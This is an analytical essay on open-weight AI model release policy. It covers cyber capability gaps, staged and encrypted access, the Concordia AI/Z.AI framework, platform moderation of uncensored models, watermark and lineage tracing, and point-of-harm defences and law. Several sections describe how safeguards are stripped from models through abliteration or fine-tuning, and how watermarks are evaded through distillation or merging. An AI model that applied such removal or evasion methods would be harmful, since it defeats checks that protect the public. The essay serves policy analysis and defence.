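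The gap between open and closed models is less clear in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, using a separate cybersecurity index on which Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. The two organisations used different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean that the gap has widened since July.

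All of these estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and concluded that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. That would turn four months into nearly eight. It also says that some private tests may exaggerate the lag, because testers sometimes reach open models through hosting companies that run them badly.

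An average lag can also hide large differences between tasks. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly more than the 83.8% Z.AI reported for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* notes that nobody had independently verified these results. If they are right, the open model had caught up at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them.

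A company that keeps its weights private therefore delays wide access to a capability by perhaps half a year, unless open developers slow down. Defenders can repair a lot of software in that time, but The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves them less time. Release is hardest to justify for the developer of the best open model, because no existing open model is as useful to attackers.

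### Between closed and open

The simplest alternative to keeping a model private or publishing everything at once is staged access. A small group first uses the model on the developer's servers, then a larger group does, and the developer publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined the model between those dates. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the most recent leading models.

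Staged access works for a model of any size, and the developer can stop at any point before releasing the weights. It fails if the early stages don't attract the people who will later misuse the model, or don't let them do what they would do with the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss letting early users fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. A developer who wants to learn about realistic misuse would leave these users' training data mostly unrestricted, because a filter gives users a reason to disguise what they are doing.

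Some developers instead let approved users download the weights. This gives researchers nearly everything a full release would, but the protection ends as soon as one copy leaks. If each of 20 recipients has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 200 recipients, it is $1-0.995^{200}$, or about 63%.

A developer can also split the model. If the user's computer holds the first and last layers, $f_1$ and $f_3$, and the developer's server keeps the middle ones, $f_2$, each output requires both machines:

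$$y=f_3\big(f_2(f_1(x))\big)$$

The developer can cut off a user by no longer answering their requests, but an attacker can try to rebuild the missing layers from what the server returns. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, and that nobody understands well how the effort required grows with the size of the model or the hidden share. Splitting is also slow, since a language model has to contact the server for every token. A delay of 50 milliseconds per token adds 50 seconds to a 1,000-token response. Most research on splitting aims to run big models on small devices or to keep users' inputs private, so it gives little evidence about security against an attacker who wants the rest of the model.

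Hardware locking ties the weights to specific secure chips, which check that the model has permission to run. A copy on any other machine is useless as long as the weights stay encrypted outside those chips. Anyone who extracts the decrypted weights from a single chip has an ordinary open-weight model. The method also needs specialised hardware that many smaller developers can't afford. Casper and colleagues expect it to help in niche applications at best, and Tse and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated such methods on a frontier model.

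Encrypted inference relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer publishes the weights $\theta$ only in encrypted form and encrypts each user's input $x$ on request. The user's computer then calculates

$$\mathrm{Eval}\big(f,\ \mathrm{Enc}(\theta),\ \mathrm{Enc}(x)\big)=\mathrm{Enc}\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

In ordinary schemes, the developer also has to decrypt the answer, because the key that decrypts it would decrypt the weights too. The weights stay secret as long as the key does, and the developer can refuse to process an input. The obstacle is scale, since existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, according to Casper and colleagues. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, which makes it thousands of times larger.

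These options preserve different benefits of open weights.

| Option | Can the developer cut off a user? | Can the user work offline? | Can researchers inspect the weights? | Practical for the largest models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access on the developer's servers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Download for approved users | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Split model | Yes, until someone rebuilds the missing layers | No | Only the released layers | Unproven, and slow |
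| Hardware locking | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | No | Not yet demonstrated |
| Encrypted inference | Yes | No | No | No |

Tse and colleagues also mention concentrating selected capabilities in separate parts of the model during pretraining and leaving those parts out of the release. Users could then run and study the rest freely. So far researchers have shown this separation only at small scale.

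### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 covers only open-weight models near the frontier in risky fields. It deals with misuse and accidents and leaves out loss of control over AI systems, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes that worse. Before release, they want a developer to do the following:

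- Estimate during planning how much more dangerous the model will be without its safeguards, since this gap tends to grow with model size.
- Test the model against the full range of tampering, including merging it with other models, compressing it and inserting hidden behaviours, and give auditors complete access to the weights.
- Compare it with existing tools and closed models, and test most intensively if it exceeds the closed frontier.
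- Repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the data, training, design, tools or form of release.

The developer then judges four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and how much harm society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable one year and unacceptable another. A model is in the green zone, where full release is allowed, only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even without safeguards. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, and the developer should suspend the release of a red one.

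The green standard directly addresses the objection about missing safeguards. But the framework has no rule for combining the four judgements into a decision, so two developers could apply it honestly to the same model and reach different results. It is also voluntary, and Z.AI, which helped write it, publishes its own open-weight models.

Z.AI's handling of GLM-5.3 shows how much discretion the framework leaves developers. In August 2026 the company announced the model but held back its weights for a planned two weeks while selected security partners used it in controlled settings. Z.AI's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model's Hugging Face page, says the model's cybersecurity skills developed faster than the company expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI had also trained it specifically to find security flaws. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher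 at Concordia AI, told The Standard that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly delayed a weight release for safety reasons before.

Z.AI released the weights in late August. Tse and colleagues present the sequence as an example of their approach and say that Z.AI had completed its safety evaluations by then, but they give no results. The Hugging Face page lists scores on sixteen benchmarks but no tampering tests, although such tests are a necessary step in the framework. Z.AI may have run such tests without publishing the results there.

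GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on ExploitBench and well above the 32.2% that Z.AI reported for Kimi K3, so a comparison with other open models would not have justified its release. The case for publishing it has to rest mainly on its value to defenders. Z.AI says that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, but nobody has published a comparable estimate of what attackers gained. The model needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), which is far beyond an ordinary laptop and limits who can use it. Even so, the Hugging Face page lists 410,074 downloads in one month, along with 37 compressed versions.

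Z.AI acknowledged at the announcement that it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public. Tse and colleagues say that if a developer later decides a published model belongs in the red zone, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem, such as the platforms that host copies.

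## Measures outside the model after release

A developer can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. But anyone who wants to misuse a copy still depends on other people. They may need a website that offers an altered version or a company that will run one for them, and most attacks have to get past defenses that others maintain, such as those of a social network, a web browser or a laboratory supplier. Controls at these points work whether or not the model refuses harmful requests, so they are almost the only measures that help when an attacker holds the weights of a toxic model.

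### Hosting platforms

A hosting platform can delete a model, restrict access to it or suspend the person who uploaded it. Tse and colleagues count platforms among the main remaining means of control after a release, because they can take over some of the identity checks and monitoring that the developer of a closed model would do. Hugging Face, the dominant platform, hosted over 2.9 million models of all kinds in July 2026, according to AI Forensics, a European non-profit.

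Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to a clause quoted in *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents.

The word "designed" is hard to apply because the maker of a model that answers every request, including requests for malicious code, can present it as a research tool. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still offered another altered GLM-5.3, which anyone could download after accepting some conditions. Other people's models marketed for cyberattacks also remained available, including one whose makers said they had tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not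 respond when asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

People share the code for altering models on GitHub. Under its policy on *Synthetic media and AI tools*, GitHub judges a project by how it is configured, marketed and documented, and by what support its maintainers give. This is a sensible way to treat tools with both good and bad uses, but it makes the wording of a description very important, because an uploader can remove evidence of intent by deleting "offensive" from a model's name while leaving its weights unchanged.

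Casper and colleagues point out that platforms also struggle to find the models that break their rules. If testing whether a model refuses took five chip-minutes on average, at $5 per chip-hour, one pass over 2.9 million models would cost about $1.2 million. A large company could afford that, but testing what each model could do after further tampering would cost far more. The refusal test would also flag every base model, and developers publish those for legitimate reasons, so someone would still have to decide which flagged models to remove.

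*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the 2025 study that counted more than 11,000 uncensored models, suggests a way to find them with less work. Lin and colleagues mapped how models on the site relate to one another and to datasets, for example through fine-tuning, merging or compression. Starting from a small set of labelled examples, a learning algorithm used these links to find other uncensored models. A platform could use such a map to decide which models to examine first. A model would probably be harder to find this way if its uploader didn't disclose where it came from.

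Hugging Face offers scans for malicious code. *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes these as a check for viruses and other code that could damage the downloader's device. The scans protect downloaders from a model's maker, but they don't protect anyone a downloader might harm with the model.

### Where platforms have more control

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", demonstrations that let people use a model in their browser. These run on the company's own cloud, so it could filter their output, which it can't do for downloaded models. The best evidence on how well it uses this control concerns image tools. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes an audit in which AI Forensics prompted nine leading image-editing models on Spaces to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven did. Only 3% of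 the Spaces in the audit had any output moderation.

The auditors then set up a decoy image editor that recorded requests without producing anything. It received 1,081 submissions within a week, and 73% of them were sexual, although nothing on the page indicated that the tool was for adult content. Other platforms and language models may attract different users. But the audit shows that a platform can have a policy against a harm and the ability to filter it, yet still do little to prevent it.

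Removing a model from one site often moves it to another. In 2025 users re-uploaded more than 5,000 image models of real people to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, banned them under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face later removed some tools of this kind, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in June 2026 that many others remained and that most of the uploaders it had identified earlier still had accounts. WXXI News reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created a tool for removing refusals, told NPR he is preparing to keep it available if platforms take altered models down.

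Even so, removal can reduce casual misuse. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but that this is different from offering altered models to everyone. Figures from Lin and colleagues imply about 179 million downloads, of which the ten most popular models accounted for at least 25 million, or 14%. Removing those ten would affect many people, though some would switch to other models. Nobody seems to have measured whether such removals reduce harm.

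### Services that run altered models

Abliteration.ai, which sells access to altered models, is named after "abliteration", a common term for removing a model's refusals by editing its weights. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the start-up, founded in 2025 and based in Palo Alto, launched a model on 31 August 2026 that is built on GLM-5.3. The company advertises the model for offensive hacking, security testing and testing AI agents. It says the alteration leaves the model's other abilities unchanged, though removing refusals can measurably weaken a model.

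The hosted service adds to the risk of misuse because it makes GLM-5.3 available to people who couldn't run it themselves. An altered copy needs an enormous amount of computing power to run at a useful speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, so a hosted service may be the only practical way for these people to use the model. But every request passes through the service's servers, so it could check identities, screen requests with a guard model, keep records and close accounts.

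Abliteration.ai does little of this. A spokesperson told Wright that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Beyond that, customers largely set their own limits with an optional moderation layer. The layer is useful to a firm that builds a product on the service and wants to restrict its users, but a customer who wants harmful output has no reason to turn it on.

Fame Systems promises on its page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* that it retains neither inputs nor outputs, and reports that it stores only operational metadata for ordinary access. Security firms have good reasons to want this privacy, since their requests may describe unrepaired weaknesses in a client's systems. But the service can't review a customer's past requests after a complaint, so the information needed to investigate abuse may be missing.

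The company also argues that identity checks are a poor way to distinguish legitimate use from abuse, and warns against access barriers that exclude smaller providers. The first point is partly right, because a verified name does not reveal what someone intends. But checks would make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name and would give investigators an initial lead. Some misuse would move to less careful services. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor quoted by Wright, expects a "grey market" of companies offering the same models without safeguards.

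None of these controls affects a private copy. When Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safeguards for a test, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests, according to Tom's Hardware. Rules for hosted services would therefore mostly affect people without the equipment or skill to run such a model themselves, a group that shrinks as smaller models improve.

### Tracing where a model came from

If an altered model turns up in an attack or on a website, investigators may want to know which model it was made from. A developer can help by adding a watermark before release, a hidden signal that identifies a model or a single copy of it. Some watermarks depend on the code that generates the text, and anyone running the model can switch them off. Watermarks built into the weights are more durable. They either make the model respond in an unusual way that investigators can test for, or leave a faint pattern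 in the weights' values.

A simplified example shows how such a pattern can survive fine-tuning. Suppose that the developer picks a secret list $w$ of $N$ random signs, each +1 or −1, and adds $\sigma w$ to $N$ of the model's weights $\theta$. Somebody then fine-tunes the model, changing each of these weights by a typical amount $\delta$. To test a suspect model with weights $\theta'$, the developer subtracts the original weights and measures how closely the difference matches the secret signs:

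$$z=\frac{(\theta'-\theta)\cdot w}{\delta\sqrt N}\approx\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\sqrt N$$

The score $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the observed match and the match expected by chance. With a million marked weights and fine-tuning changes ten times as large as the mark, $z$ is about 100, so the watermark is clearly detectable. If the changes are a thousand times as large as the mark, $z$ is about 1, and the match can't be distinguished from chance.

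The example assumes that the fine-tuning is unrelated to the secret signs and that the weights remain in their original positions. Distilling the model into a new network produces entirely different weights that don't carry the pattern. An attacker who learns the secret signs can subtract them.

When investigators have only a piece of text, as is often the case, they need a watermark that can be detected in the model's writing. Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks of this kind can become undetectable after common changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, merging, compression and pruning (deleting some of the weights). Tse and colleagues conclude that open release undermines the reliable labelling of AI-generated content, because users can run a model without the labelling code or remove a built-in label through further training.

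Lineage tests can trace a model to its parent without a watermark. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights match no better than chance, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's structure. Researchers have used such similarities to reconstruct family trees of models. Removing a model's refusals usually changes its weights little, so the altered model should be easy to trace. Models merged from several parents, distilled models, and models whose makers hide their origin are harder to trace.

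These tests are difficult to apply to a whole platform. Comparing every pair among 2.9 million models would take about 4.2 trillion tests. Comparing each model with only 300 well-known base models would still take 870 million. If one test in a million gave a false match, the platform would wrongly link about 870 models to a parent. Those errors matter if a match leads to removal or a legal claim.

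Tracing is useful for several purposes:

- A developer can show that someone is using its model in breach of the licence. Tse and colleagues note that derivatives uploaded to platforms don't reliably keep the original's restrictions on use.
- A platform that has removed a model can look for re-uploads and compressed copies of it.
- A developer that gives approved users separately marked copies can find out whose copy leaked, unless the recipients combine theirs to blur the marks.
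- Researchers can study how far a model spreads and what people do to it.

In principle, a developer could use a cryptographic proof of training to show that it had left certain data out of training without publishing the data. Outsiders could then check claims about filtering. Casper and colleagues say that generating such a proof for a model with billions of weights and trillions of pieces of training data currently requires a prohibitive amount of computation.

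Tracing does not prevent harmful output, because a watermarked model answers a dangerous question just as well as an unmarked one. Identifying the model also usually doesn't identify the person who used it. Tracing could still deter people who fear discovery, but few developers seem to rely on it. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025 and found no mention of such techniques.

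### Defences at the point of harm

Some defences target what people do with a model's output instead of the model itself. A social network can detect harassment or spam whether a person or a model wrote it. The GPT-4chan bots, for example, posted 15,000 times in 24 hours, or about once every six seconds. A site that requires accounts could detect that rate without analysing the text. An attacker can spread the posts over many accounts, but then has to create and maintain them.

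Most of a filter's flags can be wrong when abuse is rare. Suppose one message in a thousand is abusive, and a filter catches 90% of abusive messages while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 messages, it flags 90 of the 100 abusive ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flags are correct. A platform can send flagged messages to human reviewers or combine the filter with other signs of abuse, such as posting rate, but deleting everything the filter flags would mostly remove harmless messages.

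Some harms never reach a platform. An altered model running entirely on an isolated person's computer may encourage them to plan an attack. WXXI News describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found the claim because the person posted it in the chat room. Others would have had far less to notice if the person had told nobody.

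#### Software patching

Patching a software flaw protects users from any attacker who relies on it, including one with an altered copy of the best open model. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic tested whether GLM-5.3 could write complete, working attacks on Google's Chrome browser. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos. Stokel-Walker notes that these tests used known vulnerabilities. Users who had installed the relevant patches would therefore be safe from those attacks, although a capable model might also find new flaws.

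Many people install updates late, and AI may shorten the time they can safely wait. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable machines install a repair every ten days. The share still exposed after $t$ days is then

$$E(t)=2^{-t/10}$$

If an attacker needs 30 days to turn the published patch into a working attack, 12.5% of machines are still vulnerable when the attack is ready. If a model cuts that time to two days, 87% are still vulnerable. Tom's Hardware reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 could spend $20.40 to build an attack that chained several known flaws, so cost alone would deter few attackers.

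Defenders can reduce the danger by finding and fixing software flaws before more capable models become widely available. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives software developers access to a Mythos-class model for this purpose. Security researchers told NPR that companies using closed models in this way may still be ahead of attackers using open ones. This lead does little to protect old devices whose makers no longer issue fixes.

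#### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus needs physical material as well as instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks of this kind among the measures that make a society more resilient to AI.

Screening software can be improved when researchers find a weakness. Wittmann and colleagues tested several programs on harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025). The programs missed many of these proteins at first, but after an update they caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work.

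Good screening software doesn't help if DNA suppliers don't use it well. Edison, Toner and Esvelt of MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A buyer needs only one careless supplier, so the protection depends on nearly all of them screening orders carefully. Laboratories that can make their own DNA may not need to order it.

### What the law requires

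The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. According to Tse and colleagues, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attacks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity.

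Someone who modifies a model can become its provider and take on such duties. According to Tse and colleagues, the test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use computation as the main indicator, and set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, the threshold is about $3.3\times10^{24}$. The 500-step fine-tuning attack in the earlier example took $3.9\times10^{17}$ operations, less than one eight-millionth of that threshold.

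Removing a model's refusals will therefore almost never take enough computation to meet the threshold, even though it may greatly increase the risk. The threshold is only an indicator, so regulators could argue that a particular change below it still counts. More generally, Tse and colleagues say it is not yet settled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

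EU law is stricter about sexual images. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026.

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI models. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework in which the biggest American developers submit new models for a government safety check before release. Wright reports that the framework exempts all open-source models and that no other federal policy requires developers to build specific safeguards into their models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

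In late April 2026, House members attended a demonstration of models with their safeguards removed, given by NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that it was frightening how readily people could get such software on "kind of the black market". But WXXI News reported that people download the models and tools from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. Congress could therefore impose requirements on identifiable companies, though some users would move to sites that Congress can't regulate.

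Other US laws address particular harms or the largest developers. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove reported images within 48 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most compute-intensive models to report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. A start-up that alters someone else's model is unlikely to meet the revenue threshold.

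Responsibility for an open-weight model can be divided among several parties. A Chinese company trained GLM-5.3, an American platform distributes it, an American start-up sells access to an altered version, and the customer may live anywhere. Laws against fraud, hacking and violence still apply to whoever commits the crime, with or without AI, but they usually take effect only after somebody has been harmed.

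### How much resilience can do

The table compares these measures across the four cases introduced at the start. "Adversary's copies" covers both cases in which an adversary holds the weights, whether or not the model tends to refuse.

| Measure | Who acts | Which cases it reaches | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing altered models | Hosting platform | Adversary's copies, but only before download | Re-uploading, using another site, altering a model themselves |
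| Identity checks and filters on a service | Company that runs the model | Both cases in which a defender holds the weights | Using another service or a private copy |
| Watermarks and lineage tests | Developer, platform or investigator | All four, if someone can examine or query the model; stops no output | Distillation, merging, hiding the model's origin |
| Abuse detection, patching, DNA screening | Social network, software maker, DNA supplier | All four, if the misuse passes through that point | Choosing a target or supplier with weak defences |
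| Duties on developers | Regulators | Mainly a developer's choices before release | Working in another country or staying below the thresholds |

Only defences at the point of harm can stop misuse of a copy that an adversary already has, which is a good reason to rely on them most. They don't require every developer to be careful, and they also work against attackers who don't use AI. Open models can strengthen them, since defenders can run the same models on their own systems. Under Tse and colleagues' framework, better defences can also make acceptable a release that would otherwise be too risky.

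One objection is that some defences take longer to build than attackers need. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Many organisations can repair their most important software in that time, but replacing old equipment in hospitals or power stations can take years. In biology, even the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine, which was developed exceptionally fast, was approved about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

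How much failure a society can tolerate also depends on the harm. A defence that stops 97% of attempts lets 30 of every 1,000 attempted frauds succeed, which is costly but bearable. The same defence would have about a 26% chance ($1-0.97^{10}$) of failing at least once against ten independent attempts to start a pandemic.

Supporters of resilience can reply that people can put defences in place before the weights are published. DNA suppliers can screen orders now, and a staged release gives software makers time to fix flaws before everyone has the weights. This answers the objection where a defence already exists and needs only wider use. If no adequate defence exists, or building one would take years, a developer can prevent the harm only by keeping the knowledge out of the model or not publishing the weights.

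Defenders can rely mostly on resilience against spam, fraud and routine hacking, because they can learn from failures and recover. For an engineered pandemic, the defence has to be in place before the model is released. A developer that cites DNA screening as a reason to publish a model with strong biological knowledge should first find out how many suppliers would refuse a dangerous order.
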